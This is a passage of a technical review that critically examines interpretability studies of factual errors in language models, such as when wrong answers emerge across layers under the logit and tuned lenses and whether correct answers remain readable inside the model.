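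*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests models on 2,925 questions that each pair a right scientist with a wrong one. Every model setting made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, which is another reason not to assume that errors favour famous names. One Claude setting, for example, erred on 17% of the questions where the wrong scientist was more famous and on 34% of the rest.

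Neither study measured the frequency of first tokens, which can differ from the popularity of the person or place. For example, the name of an obscure director called John still begins with a very common token. Token frequency is therefore a plausible explanation of the early wrong answers, but nobody has shown this.

### Right and wrong answers drawn from the same list

Multiple-choice questions remove much of this problem, because right and wrong answers are letters from the same short list. Kim, Yoo and Oh (*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, 2025) applied the tuned lens to five models on 11 multiple-choice datasets. They averaged the probability of the model's final choice at each layer, separately for right and wrong answers. Both curves rose abruptly at the same layers, but the curve for wrong answers ended lower.

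They also measured prediction depth, the layer at which the eventual answer reaches first place among the options and stays there. This is the last crossing with the threshold set at rank 1. Prediction depth tended to be slightly greater for wrong answers. Its correlation with being wrong was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and task, but it exceeded 0.3 in only 27, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for just 9% of the variance.

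Wrong answers settled later, which is the opposite of what the "less effort" hypothesis would suggest, although the two studies differ in both task and measure. The delay need not reflect a separate mechanism. When two options are nearly tied, a small contribution from a late layer can swap them, so these questions tend to settle late, and models probably also get more of them wrong. Choosing a letter is also a poor test of recall, since the correct answer is already in the prompt and several of the datasets test reading or logic.

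Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, kept open questions but limited the correct answers to 62 countries, cities, languages and sports. For each answer, Rana averaged the model's internal states over all the questions to which it gave that answer, rightly or wrongly. The model's state on a new question counts as readable if the nearest average, among answers of the same type, is the one for the answer the model goes on to give. The method doesn't use the model's output matrix. Removing the output directions of all the answer names from the states barely changed the results late in the network, so the measure seems to capture more than the rank of a word.

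In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of readable states jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15 and later peaked at 94%. The other three models had similar jumps, between 62% and 71% of the way through the network.

Rana concludes that models place wrong answers in the same way as right ones. The figures for late layers support this. Llama answered about 37% of the plain questions wrongly, and at the peak 6% of all states were unreadable. Even if all of those states belonged to wrong answers, about five in six wrong answers would still lie nearest the average for the answer given. (This is approximate, because the percentages cover slightly different sets of questions.) At layer 15, though, 29% of states were still unreadable, enough to include most of the wrong answers. The combined curve therefore doesn't rule out that wrong answers become readable a few layers later than right ones.

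### Late recall or failed recall

Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, followed the gold token on every question, whatever the model answered, and concluded that factual knowledge appears abruptly in the final layers. Gao calls this late crystallization. The measure behind it is the factual emergence point (FEP), a first crossing with a threshold of 10:

FEP = the smallest layer L at which the gold token's logit-lens rank is 10 or better

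If the gold token never enters the top 10 at an intermediate layer, Gao sets the FEP to the final layer. On the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, this rule applied to 27.1% of gold tokens in Mistral-7B, 71.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, 85.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, 89.8% in Gemma-7B and 93.4% in Pythia-6.9B.

This rule doesn't require the gold token to reach the top 10 at the final layer either. In the eight-layer example, suppose that "Washington" had never ranked better than 40th and the model had answered "New York". This failure to recall would have an FEP of 8, the same as a late recall in which "Washington" jumped from 40th place to first at the last step. Gao labels the category "final / never" in the table of results, but discusses all of it as knowledge that emerges at the end.

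Failures are probably common in this data. Gao included every question, whether or not the model answered it correctly. On the benchmark's multiple-choice version, the three models for which Gao reports scores gave the true answer the highest probability on only 19 to 22% of questions. That score compares whole answers rather than first tokens, so it can't be converted into a failure rate for the FEP. Many TruthfulQA answers are also full sentences, so the gold token may be a word like "The" or "No" that a correct reply could omit.

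*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports where the gold token ranked when models answered incorrectly with at least 95% confidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, its median final rank was between 16 and 42, depending on the model, and 19 to 35% of gold tokens finished outside the top 100. Gao's rule would count such a token as knowledge that emerged at the last layer, unless it had entered the top 10 at an earlier layer.

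Gao's control experiment shows the same thing happening. It applies the FEP to sentiment classification, where the model labels a film review as positive or negative, and compares the results with a subset of 200 factual questions:

| Model | "Late" on sentiment | "Late" on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5% | 84.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.0% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 70.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 93.4% |
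| Gemma-7B | 100% | 89.8% |

Gao takes the low figures for Qwen and Mistral as evidence that late emergence is specific to facts. Pythia and Gemma scored 100% because they could not do the sentiment task without examples, so Gao leaves them out of the comparison. A model that fails at a task can therefore score 100% "late" on it. Such failure could also account for much of the right-hand column, and Gao doesn't rule this out.

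Another check replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens. The share of late answers in Qwen hardly changed, at 85.7%, and Gao takes this to rule out a fault in the lens. The result is reasonable evidence for that, but it can't distinguish late recall from failed recall, because a gold token that the model never promotes should stay out of the top 10 under either lens.

Gao also found that logical questions had an average FEP of 22.1 out of 28 layers in Qwen, while every question about history, psychology or weather had an FEP of exactly 28. Gao interprets this to mean that models compute some answers early and retrieve memorised ones late. But a category would also score 28 if the model failed on every question in it.

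On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Gao classified 98.2% of answers as late. Gupta and colleagues, however, found that the valid option letters had usually reached the top ranks by the middle of the network on the same benchmark. They used different models and put four worked examples in each prompt. Gao doesn't say whether the MMLU test tracked letters or the text of the answers, so the results may not conflict. If it tracked letters, the 98.2% figure may be so high because a base model with no examples to copy often doesn't answer with a letter.

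Neither reading easily explains why multiplying the output of Qwen's final normalisation by 1.5 raised the share of late answers from 85.9% to 95.7%. If this only multiplies every logit by 1.5, the ranks, and therefore the FEP, should stay the same. The intervention may also have changed something else, but the result makes the exact percentages a little harder to trust.

The FEP can also err in the opposite direction. It records only when the gold token first enters the top 10, so a gold token that does so at layer 21 and is later overtaken by another token counts as having emerged at layer 21, even though the model answers incorrectly. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) study such errors in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, where the gold token is readable at an intermediate layer but gets too little support at the output. Wrong answers can therefore fall among both the early and the late cases.

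Gao and Gupta et al. both tested Pythia-6.9B. By Gao's method, 93.4% of gold tokens were absent until the last layer. Gupta et al. kept only correct tokens and found that single-token answers emerged at about layer 15 of 32, and the first tokens of longer answers between about layers 25 and 27. The two studies used different questions and lenses, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that correct recall in Pythia usually appears before the last layer and that many of Gao's late cases are failures.

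Gao also ran a small test on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, in which the share of late answers fell from 85.9% to 37.3%. Instruction tuning may have moved recall to earlier layers, or the tuned model may have got the gold token into its top 10 more often. The gold tokens' final ranks would help distinguish these explanations, but Gao doesn't report them.

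## The same question with a right and a wrong answer

When right and wrong answers belong to different questions, any difference between them may come from the questions. Comparing right and wrong answers about the same fact removes much of this problem. Suppose a model completes "The capital city of the USA is" with "Washington" but answers "New York" under another wording. Both runs have the same country, relation and gold token, "Washington". A difference between the rank trajectories of "Washington" in the two runs therefore can't come from one capital having a more common name than another.

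Matching the questions doesn't control for differences between the emitted tokens, such as the different frequencies of "Washington" and "New". A matched design therefore gives a clean comparison of the gold token across two runs, but a much less clean one between the right answer and the wrong answer.

### Two wordings of one fact

*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, by Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), was the first study of this kind. They wrote usually three or four wordings for each relation in CounterFact, which gave more than 30,000 prompts. The wordings for capitals include a statement to complete ("The capital city of France is") and a question with the start of an answer ("What is France's capital city? It is"). They ran the prompts through Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, and always took the most probable next token. They counted an output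 as correct if the right answer appeared within its first ten tokens. If the model got one wording of a fact right and another wrong, they treated the failure as an error about a known fact.

They read the state at the last position of each prompt and plotted three curves: the correct token in the successful run, the correct token in the failed run, and the wrong token in the failed run. The table gives the peak of each curve under the logit lens. For each relation, among the layers before the output, they found the one where the token most often ranked first, or in the top five, and averaged these peaks over relations.

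| Token and run | Ranks first | Ranks in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct token, successful run | 78% | 93% |
| Correct token, failed run | 31% | 57% |
| Wrong token, failed run | 68% | 93% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that these errors come from failed recall, because the model usually doesn't extract the correct answer in the failed run. The first two rows are the clean comparison, and the gap between them is large. But the gold token reaches the top five in 57% of failed runs, so recall doesn't seem to have failed altogether. The 31% is also a minimum for how often the correct answer ranked first at some layer, because it is measured at a single layer. If "Washington" ranks first only at layer 22 on one prompt and "Paris" only at layer 26 on another, no single layer's figure includes both.

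In those runs the model seems to have retrieved the answer and then lost it, which looks more like a lost competition. Jiang and colleagues show one such case. At the layers where extraction happens, the correct token was about as probable as in the successful run, but later layers suppressed it. The figures for failed runs could be inflated, however, because some gold tokens may rise only because they are common answers of the right type, an effect for which the study has no baseline. Also, if the model writes "San Diego" where the answer is "San Francisco", the gold token "San" ranks first even though the answer is wrong.

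It is also uncertain how many of the facts were really known. One correct answer can be a lucky guess or the product of a shortcut, and Saynova and colleagues found that many CounterFact prompts allow such shortcuts. A model that guesses "French" as a singer's native language under one wording and "English" under another would be counted in this data as having failed to recall something it knew.

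### When the wrong answer becomes readable

The two lenses give opposite results on whether the correct or the wrong token becomes readable first. With the tuned lens, correct answers mostly became readable around layer 20, and the wrong token was readable earlier, sometimes from the first layer. With the logit lens, the wrong token became readable only in the last two layers, after the correct one.

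Jiang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. A correct answer passes through an extraction point, after which the model keeps it in a form that the output matrix can read. A wrong answer starts as a guess in the early layers, without extraction, and the model converts it into that form only at the end. If this is right, correct and incorrect answers come from different procedures.

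The tuned-lens result also agrees with Gupta and colleagues' finding that wrong answers to ordinary questions emerge early. Gupta and colleagues removed non-answers but compared different questions, while Jiang and colleagues matched the facts but kept the non-answers, so each study has a control the other lacks. Their agreement would be fairly strong evidence, except that token frequency could explain both results.

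In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. Given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it continued with "not clear from the provided biographical information". The tuned lens gave the wrong token, "not", a noticeable probability from the first layer onwards. But "not" often follows "It is", whoever the question is about, so an early layer could favour it before the model had used any information about Barrow.

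Token frequency might also explain why the lenses disagree. Gupta and colleagues found that in early layers, the logit lens gives frequent tokens far too little probability, while the tuned lens gives them close to their average probability in the model's final output. A frequent token like "not" would then appear in early layers under the tuned lens but only in late layers under the logit lens, even if the model produced errors and correct answers by the same mechanism.

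How much this matters depends on how many errors begin with such words. Jiang and colleagues sorted a random sample of about 200 errors by hand. Their counts add up to 109 wrong entities, 38 expressions of uncertainty and 57 irrelevant continuations, so only 53% of the sample was incorrect recall in the sense that the model named a wrong answer of the right type. The curves average over all three kinds. Jiang and colleagues don't give separate curves for the wrong entities, which would have shown whether "New York" also appears early.

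Kim and colleagues found that the curves for right and wrong letters rose together in multiple-choice questions, which lends some support to this suspicion. Their results don't refute Jiang and colleagues, because the task was different, but they suggest that the difference in timing may depend on the kind of token the model emits.

### The role of the MLPs

Jiang and colleagues also asked which parts of the network produce the errors. They used the output matrix to estimate how much each attention layer and each MLP at the last position raised or lowered the logit of the token of interest. In successful runs, attention and MLPs both contributed strongly to the correct token, mostly around layer 20. In failed runs, some support for the correct token still appeared around that layer, but MLPs near the end of the network lowered the correct token's logit and raised the wrong token's. Jiang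 and colleagues therefore attribute the errors more to MLPs than to attention.

In a second test, they set the output of one attention layer or MLP to zero at one position at a time, on more than 200 pairs of prompts. Zeroing outputs at the subject's position had little effect on the model's answer in failed runs but a larger effect in successful ones. From both tests, they infer that in failed runs, early layers process the question poorly, so middle layers extract too little information, leaving the correct answer too weak to beat a competing answer that the late MLPs support.

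This account plausibly explains some errors. The weak effect of the subject fits a failed stage or a guess, but it also fits a hedge. A model can write "not clear" without recalling who Isaac Barrow was, and a late MLP that promotes "not" may be starting a refusal instead of supporting a false fact. The logit estimates can also mislead, because a late MLP that lowers the logits of all cities by the same amount appears to suppress "Washington" but doesn't change which city ranks highest.

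### Detecting errors from the curves

If the emitted token's probability rises differently across layers when the answer is wrong, the shape of that curve should distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. Jiang and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, on the token's probability at each layer. Classifying an output this way doesn't require the correct answer, so in principle the SVM could check new outputs. For Llama-2-7B-chat, it classified 83.9% of outputs correctly with the logit-lens curve, 85.4% with the tuned-lens curve and 87.9% with both (the paper's main result, reported as 88%). With both curves, accuracy was 87.8% for the 13-billion-parameter version, 86.5% for OPT-6.7B and 82.2% for Pythia-6.9B.

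The 88% accuracy is hard to judge because Jiang and colleagues don't state what share of the outputs were wrong. If 75% were wrong, a classifier that labeled every output wrong would be 75% accurate. They also shuffled all the curves before setting aside 20% for testing, so the training data could include other wordings of a test fact and other facts in the same wording. A safer split would hold out every curve for the facts and templates used in testing.

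It is also unclear whether the classifier needs the earlier layers at all. The curve seems to include the last layer, where the lens gives the model's actual confidence in its output, and wrong answers tend to have lower confidence. Jiang and colleagues don't report how well a classifier would do with that confidence alone. Kim and colleagues, who cite this work, think their own results challenge simple methods of detecting uncertainty from such curves, and call for more rigorous tests that include errors on known facts. The classifier may detect errors quite well on this dataset, but some of its success probably comes from separating "not" and "the" from names.

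### How much the wording changes by itself

Rewording a prompt can change the form of the expected answer as well as its accuracy. The next word after "In the field of" should be a noun, while "It is" could be followed by a noun, a full sentence or a refusal. The model's internal activity may differ between two wordings even when both produce correct answers, so researchers need to measure that difference before they attribute the remaining difference between correct and incorrect runs to the error.

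In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models for each of 3,000 facts twice, once alone and once in a longer question that asked for five related facts. Nearly all the models were more accurate when asked for one fact at a time. In the long questions, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth.

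In four small Qwen models, they then looked for the attention heads and MLPs that mattered to each answer. They deleted each component in turn, ranked the components by how far the answer's logit fell, and kept the smallest set from the top of the ranking that restored 90% of the original logit. They did this for 240 pairs of short and long answers, half with both answers right and half with only one right. They measured the overlap between a pair's two sets by dividing the number of components in both by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.316 when both answers were right and 0.272 when one was wrong.

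The difference is statistically significant and is in the direction we would expect if errors used other components. But it is small compared with the effect of changing the question alone. Even when both answers were right, less than a third of the components appeared in both sets. Someone who compared only a right answer to the short question with a wrong answer to the long one would find an overlap of 0.272 and might attribute all of the mismatch to the error.

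Even the remaining gap of 0.044 may come from differences in wording rather than correctness. Two right answers to one question usually share words, while a right and a wrong answer mostly don't, and the model probably needs somewhat different components to produce different words, whether or not the answer is right. Pairs in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice would help separate these explanations, but Obaid ul Islam and colleagues left out pairs with two wrong answers.

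One way to deal with the change of token is to follow the same two tokens under both wordings. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which studies paraphrases that turn a right answer into a wrong one, uses the measure

D(l) = log p(l, gold) − log p(l, wrong)

where p(l, ·) is the probability of a token as read at layer l, and "wrong" is the first token of the answer that the paraphrase produced. If the wrong token has an advantage because it is common, it should have much the same advantage under both wordings, and the comparison largely removes it. In two cases, where the wrong answers were "film" and "English", the original wording built up a preference for the correct token in later layers and the paraphrase moved it towards the wrong one.

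The late part of this result was almost certain in advance because the researchers chose paraphrases that change the answer. D must therefore normally end above zero for one wording and below zero for the other. The layer at which the two curves separate would be more informative, especially over many pairs.

### One prompt, two outcomes

Researchers can avoid rewording the question by sampling from the same prompt many times. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, drew 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two wrong completions. For the capital of Myanmar, it gave the right answer (Naypyidaw) 3 times and a wrong one, such as Yangon, 17 times.

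The right and wrong runs are the same computation until the software draws the first token. The model produces one set of probabilities, and chance decides between the two cities. In these cases, right and wrong answers don't come from different mechanisms, at least for the first token. A detector that reads the state at the end of the prompt could indicate that an error is likely, but it couldn't predict which runs will contain one.

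This design covers only questions for which the model gives both the right and the wrong answer a reasonable probability. Few of Akarlar's 27 prompts test plain recall. Only 4 were ordinary factual questions, all about capitals, while 13 contained a false premise and 8 asked about something invented.

Akarlar also patched states between right and wrong runs after the first token. Copying a state from a wrong run into a right one made the output wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, while the reverse corrected at most 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that the model falls into errors easily and has trouble recovering from them. But each figure is the best of 28 layers, with only 24 trials per layer. New samples without patching were correct 10.4% of the time, which is a fair baseline for the 33.3%. The 87.5% should instead be compared with how often new samples are wrong, which could also be high on these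 prompts. The two runs also contain different words after the first token, so their states would differ even if correctness had no effect on them. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the split, not its cause.

### Giving the model the answer

In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) controls the answer by adding it to the prompt. The method, forced completion, uses 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each with one right and one wrong answer that Marín describes as single tokens. One question is whether to drive or walk to a car wash 100 metres away to wash the car. The model processes the question three times, with "Drive" added, with "Walk" added and with nothing added. Marín ran the method on seven models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and excluded one, Qwen2 1.5B, because it splits many of the answers into several tokens.

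At each layer, Marín subtracts the state without an answer from the state with the right answer, and does the same for the wrong answer. The two resulting displacement vectors had almost equal average lengths, with a ratio within 5.5% of 1 in the layers reported, so the wrong answer moves the state about as far as the right one does. Their directions differed, with a cosine that fell to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle of the network. If the vectors are equally long, a cosine of 0.65 means the two answered states are 0.84 times as far from each other as each is from the unanswered state.

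Marín then used the logit lens to find the right token's share of the combined probability of the two answers:

κ = p(right) / (p(right) + p(wrong))

With the right answer added, κ ended between 0.72 and 0.93 in the six remaining models. With the wrong answer added, it fell as low as 0.08 in three of them. At 0.08, the wrong token is 11.5 times as probable as the right one. Marín says that, from outside, this pattern looks like the model rejecting a wrong answer, but acknowledges that the model may instead be conforming to the token it was given.

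The second reading seems more natural, because in both runs the model favours whichever answer was just added. Rejection would look more like "Drive" gaining on "Walk" after "Walk" appeared. The lens decodes the state at the added token, where the model is predicting what follows the answer. Intermediate states often still encode the current token, which could be enough to make the state at "Walk" favour "Walk". The apparent asymmetry between the runs also comes partly from the summary, which compares the lowest value at any layer (0.08) with values at the last layer (0.72 to 0.93).

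Adding a third answer, such as "Lamp", that is unrelated to the question but about as common as the other two would distinguish between the interpretations. If the state moved just as far and the lens then ranked "Lamp" above "Drive", the model would just be adjusting to whatever token it received. If "Walk" had an effect that "Lamp" did not, the model would be responding to something more specific about the wrong answer. Marín considers this missing control the most important next experiment. It would also help to read the lens before adding any answer, because for some questions the model may already rank the "wrong" token highest.

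Marín also tested whether the difference lies in a single layer, by copying the state from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one. In LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, copying did not consistently restore the right token at any layer or group of layers. Marín considers this consistent with a process that builds up over many layers, though the result doesn't rule out a local mechanism that the test missed.

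The result is puzzling because the design as described should give full recovery at every layer. The two runs contain the same text up to the added token, and information only flows forward, so replacing the whole state at that token should remove every difference between the wrong run and the right one, even at the first layer. A third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, did show about full recovery at every layer, but Marín excluded it, arguing that a first-layer patch can't restore the answer. Some of its values exceeded full recovery, so that test may well have had a fault, but the null results in the other two models need an explanation just as much.

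The runs may have differed by more than one token. The sample answers in Marín's appendix are whole sentences, such as "Drive. You need the car at the car wash." The two displacement vectors also had a cosine of 1.00 before the first layer. This would make sense if both states came from the same closing full stop, but it is odd if they came from two different words. Longer answers might also explain Marín's finding that attention to words carrying the relevant rule is higher when the answer is right. In the medical and financial samples, several of those words, including "bleeding" and "default", occur only in the explanation attached to the right answer.

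## When the correct answer can be read inside the model but is not given

If the logit lens shows "Washington" near the top at a middle layer and the model still answers "New York", the model may have retrieved the right answer but given another token a higher logit. *On the Tip of the Tongue*, by Ruscio and Thompson, measures how often the correct answer can be read inside a model that answers wrongly, and tries to explain why the model doesn't output it.

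### Read, write and the selection margin

Ruscio and Thompson ask two questions about the correct (gold) token. The first, Read, is whether a particular method can decode the token from the model's middle layers. The second, Write, is whether the model's final logits rank it first. They ask these instead of whether the model "knows" the answer because reasonable tests of knowledge disagree about which facts a model knows.

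They measure write with the selection margin, which is positive when the gold token comes first:

M = z(a) − z(b)

Here z is a token's final logit, a is the gold token and b is its strongest competitor. Only tokens that contain a letter or digit count as competitors, which excludes line breaks.

A token's logit is the length of its vector in the output matrix multiplied by how far the final state extends in that vector's direction, which Ruscio and Thompson call support. The length is the same for every prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector for "Washington" has length 2 and its support is 6, so its logit is 12. If the logit for "New" is 15, the margin is −3 and "New" is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "Washington". "Washington" could still be readable if it scored higher in the middle layers than "Chicago", "Boston" and other plausible answers.

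### How many failures are readable

The main experiment tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 PopQA questions each. Ruscio and Thompson later repeated it on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt began with three worked examples, because base models otherwise often start with introductory words, which push the answer out of the first position. The gold token did not come first on 358 to 426 of the 500 questions, depending on the model.

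Some of these failures aren't incorrect recall. A model may begin with a different accepted name for the right answer, which seems to have happened in roughly 24 of the 358 failures in Llama-3.1-8B. Hedged answers also count as failures, though the worked examples probably make hedging rare.

To decide whether a failure is readable, Ruscio and Thompson compare the gold token with decoys, which are the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. The failure counts as readable if the gold token's best score in the layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the network is higher than every decoy's best score there. The decoys provide a baseline for common answers of the right type, which Jiang and colleagues' comparison of wordings lacked.

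They applied the test with three readers. The first is the logit lens. The second, like the tuned lens, applies a learned linear correction at each layer. They fitted it on 1,500 other questions without using the answers. The third is a probe trained on the same questions to pick the gold token from among the decoys. As a control, they trained another probe the same way, but with a random candidate marked as correct each time. The table gives the range over the eight models.

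| Reader | Share of failures that are readable |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Tuned reader | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| All three together | 9.8–16.0% |
| Control probe with shuffled labels | 10.0–14.9% |

Picking at random among nine candidates would select the gold token 11% of the time, about as often as the control probe did. The trained probe beat the control by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model. This is good evidence that the middle layers contain some information about which answer is correct, even when the model gives a different one.

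The similar ranges in the last two rows of the table don't show that the agreement among the three readers is noise, because the control probe is a single reader and three independent readers would rarely flag the same failure by chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three flagged 13.4% of failures, compared with about 4.6% expected if each had flagged failures independently at its observed rate. Still, the readers often flag different failures. Of the failures that at least one of the logit lens and the tuned reader flagged, both flagged only 36 to 59%. It therefore makes little sense to call a particular failure readable without naming the reader.

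The control also doesn't show how much of the information concerns the subject of the question. Suppose 30% of the questions about people's occupations have the answer "politician". A probe that always preferred "politician" would count the gold token as readable whenever the model failed on one of those questions, whoever the person was. The trained probe could learn this preference, but the control probe could not, because its random labels contained no popular answers. Ruscio and Thompson note that they did not permute the answers across facts. Permuting them within each relation would have been a stronger control, because it would have kept the popular answers popular while breaking their link to the subject.

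Even taken at face value, the results suggest that in most failures the correct answer can't be read inside the model. Under the logit lens, 58 to 77% of gold tokens ranked below at least one decoy. Some of these facts may be missing from the model, and others may be in a form that the lens can't decode. The test for readability is also fairly easy to pass. A gold token could rank 500th in the whole vocabulary and still outrank all eight decoys, which need not include the wrong answer that the model eventually gives.

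### Raising the support for the correct answer

Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final state to see what it would take to change the answer. They raised the support for the gold token to T, the median support that gold tokens had when the same model answered correctly. If h is the final state, u is the direction of the gold token's output vector and s is its current support, the edited state is

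h′ = h + (T − s)u

In the invented example, let T be 8. The edit raises the support for "Washington" from 6 to 8 and its logit from 12 to 16. The logit for "New" also rises, because the output vectors of the two tokens partly point the same way. If it rises by 0.3 for each unit of support added, it goes from 15 to 15.6. The margin becomes 0.4, and the model starts its answer with "Washington".

This edit put the gold token first in 83.0 to 92.2% of failures in the eight main models. Moving the state the same distance in a random direction did so in at most 0.6%. Setting only the strongest competitor's support to its usual level in correct runs worked in 2.6 to 7.6%. Raising the gold token's support worked less often in smaller Qwen3 models. It worked in 47.0% of failures in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 85.4% in the 14-billion-parameter model.

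The recovery rate depends heavily on the target level of support. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was 31.9% when the target was the 25th percentile of support in correct runs, 83.0% at the median and 96.5% at the 75th percentile. The model sometimes answers correctly with support at the 25th percentile, so "the usual level of support" is a looser standard than it sounds.

These results show that adding support for the gold token is enough to change the first token, but not that a lack of support arising late in the network caused the error. To make the edit, the experimenter has to know that the answer is "Washington", and then adds "Washington" directly to the state from which the model picks its output. This would work whether the model had lost the fact at the last layer, failed to retrieve it or never learned it. A similar edit towards "Boston" would probably make many models answer "Boston", and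 would be a more informative control than a random direction, which barely changes the logit of any particular token. Ruscio and Thompson acknowledge that the edit doesn't identify the main cause of the errors.

When the edit fails, it is usually because the arithmetic guarantees that the original competitor will still score higher. If "New" had started at 15.8 in the example, it would have ended at 16.4 and still beaten "Washington" at 16. One can calculate this before making the edit. In the eight models, the original competitor was bound to stay ahead in 7.3 to 16.4% of failures, and none of those recovered. This agreement is a useful check that the code implements the formula correctly, but it isn't a successful prediction about the model.

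An earlier version of the paper got this part wrong because Ruscio and Thompson's code normalised a final state that their software had already normalised. The top token computed from the doubly normalised state matched the model's real one on 16 to 88% of test prompts, compared with 96 to 100% after the correction. The earlier version divided models into those limited by weak support for the answer and those limited by a strong competitor. It also claimed that raising the gold token's support almost never helped in Qwen2.5-3B, where the corrected figure is 90.7%. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew the division. They had also changed the prompts and the set of failures, so the coding error may not account for the whole difference. Anyone who applies the logit lens to a stored final state can make the same mistake, and comparing the result with the model's own logits is an easy way to catch it.

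### From the first token to the whole answer

Ruscio and Thompson also applied the edit during text generation, changing the state at the first step and then letting the model continue normally. The first token was right about as often as before, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5 to 38.0% of the failures. In the Qwen3 models, where they also ran the procedure without the edit, the edit still raised the share of correct answers from 1.5–5.0% to 20.7–37.1%.

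One reason for the gap is that a first token such as "San" may fit several answers. Supplying the first token and checking how the model continues is also a behavioural test of whether it has the fact. If the model could produce the whole answer with only a little help at the start, it should usually continue correctly. It mostly doesn't, which suggests that many of these failures involve more than the correct first token narrowly losing to another.

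Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found the same gap without editing anything in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*. They added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin an accepted name for the correct answer. In nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, this total was at least 0.2 for 16 to 47% of wrong answers, and the share grew with model size. In about 80% of those cases, the first token was right and the answer went wrong later, as when the model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith".

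Yeom and colleagues conclude that the correct answer was often available when the model chose another. The evidence is weak for cases like this one, because both names begin with "Adam," and a high probability for "Adam" may have come entirely from Adam Levine. Cases where the first token was wrong are more convincing, but they made up only 2.9 to 10.2% of all wrong answers.

One of those cases shows a limit of the selection margin. The correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and the model gave probabilities of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C". Each can begin an accepted name, and together they had 0.49, but the most likely single token was "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, at 0.312. With "Saint" as the gold token, the margin is about −0.25, even though the right answer had more total probability than the wrong token.

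Yeom and colleagues compared 128 such failures in Qwen3.5-9B with correct answers whose total probability was also at least 0.2. The most probable form averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. Much of this difference follows from how they chose the groups, since a token that is not the most probable cannot have a probability above 0.5. They also report that splitting probability between names matters less in large instruction-tuned models, where failures tend to occur because the wrong token is itself very probable.

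### Readable failures are not easier to repair

Ruscio and Thompson paired each readable failure with an unreadable one that had nearly the same selection margin. The edit repaired the readable failures less often in all eight models, by 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear in five. This suggests that a readable gold token is not one the model had almost written, because the edit should then have repaired readable failures more often.

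These comparisons are provisional because the code matched records by question text and could mix up repeated questions. The Qwen3 runs, which don't have this fault, showed a similar pattern. Readable failures recovered 7.9 to 30.8 points less often, with a clear difference in three of the five models.

The edit may explain part of this, because it raises the gold token to a fixed level rather than by a fixed amount. Suppose that "Washington" has a logit of 12 and "New" has 15 in one failure, while in another they have 14 and 17. Both margins are −3, but raising "Washington" to 16 can repair only the first. In the Qwen3 pairs, the readable gold tokens started with more support, as in the second case, but the support for their competitors wasn't clearly higher, so Ruscio and Thompson leave the explanation open.

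The result means that being able to read the correct answer in the middle of the network is not a reliable sign that the model came close to giving it. The correct answer may still have had strong support and lost to an answer with even stronger support.

### The competitor's head start

Some tokens tend to get high logits on every prompt, and a wrong answer may win partly for this reason. To measure the effect, Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final state over all 500 questions and split each state into this average and whatever was particular to the prompt. Since logits are linear in the final state, the margin splits in the same way:

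M = M(average) + M(prompt)

If the margin of −3 between "Washington" and "New" consisted of −1.2 from the average state and −1.8 from the prompt, the average state would already favour "New", and the prompt would increase its lead.

In 66.9 to 82.1% of failures, the average state gave a higher logit to the wrong token that won than to the correct one. Its logits also correlated with how common tokens are in ordinary text, at 0.50 to 0.57. Averaging over neutral Wikipedia text instead of the questions gave similar results. Some of the preference for wrong tokens is expected, because the comparison uses whichever competitor won, and tokens that start with higher logits win more often. But the preference is consistent with common tokens having an advantage when a model answers wrongly.

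Removing that advantage rarely produces the right answer. Ruscio and Thompson found a direction in the final state that raises the logits of frequent tokens, and deleted it. The gold token then ranked first in only 1.7 to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5 to 2.1% after a random change of the same size. In the Qwen3 models, deleting the direction worked no better than the random change. Relative to the random change, the deletion helped the gold token by about 1.1 logits in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.3 in Mistral-7B, which was seldom enough to rank it first.

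Token frequency therefore seems to make some wrong answers more likely, but not to determine most of them. This applies only to the final choice, so frequency could still explain why wrong answers seem to emerge early under the tuned lens, because that effect arises in the first few layers.

### Moving support from one wording to another

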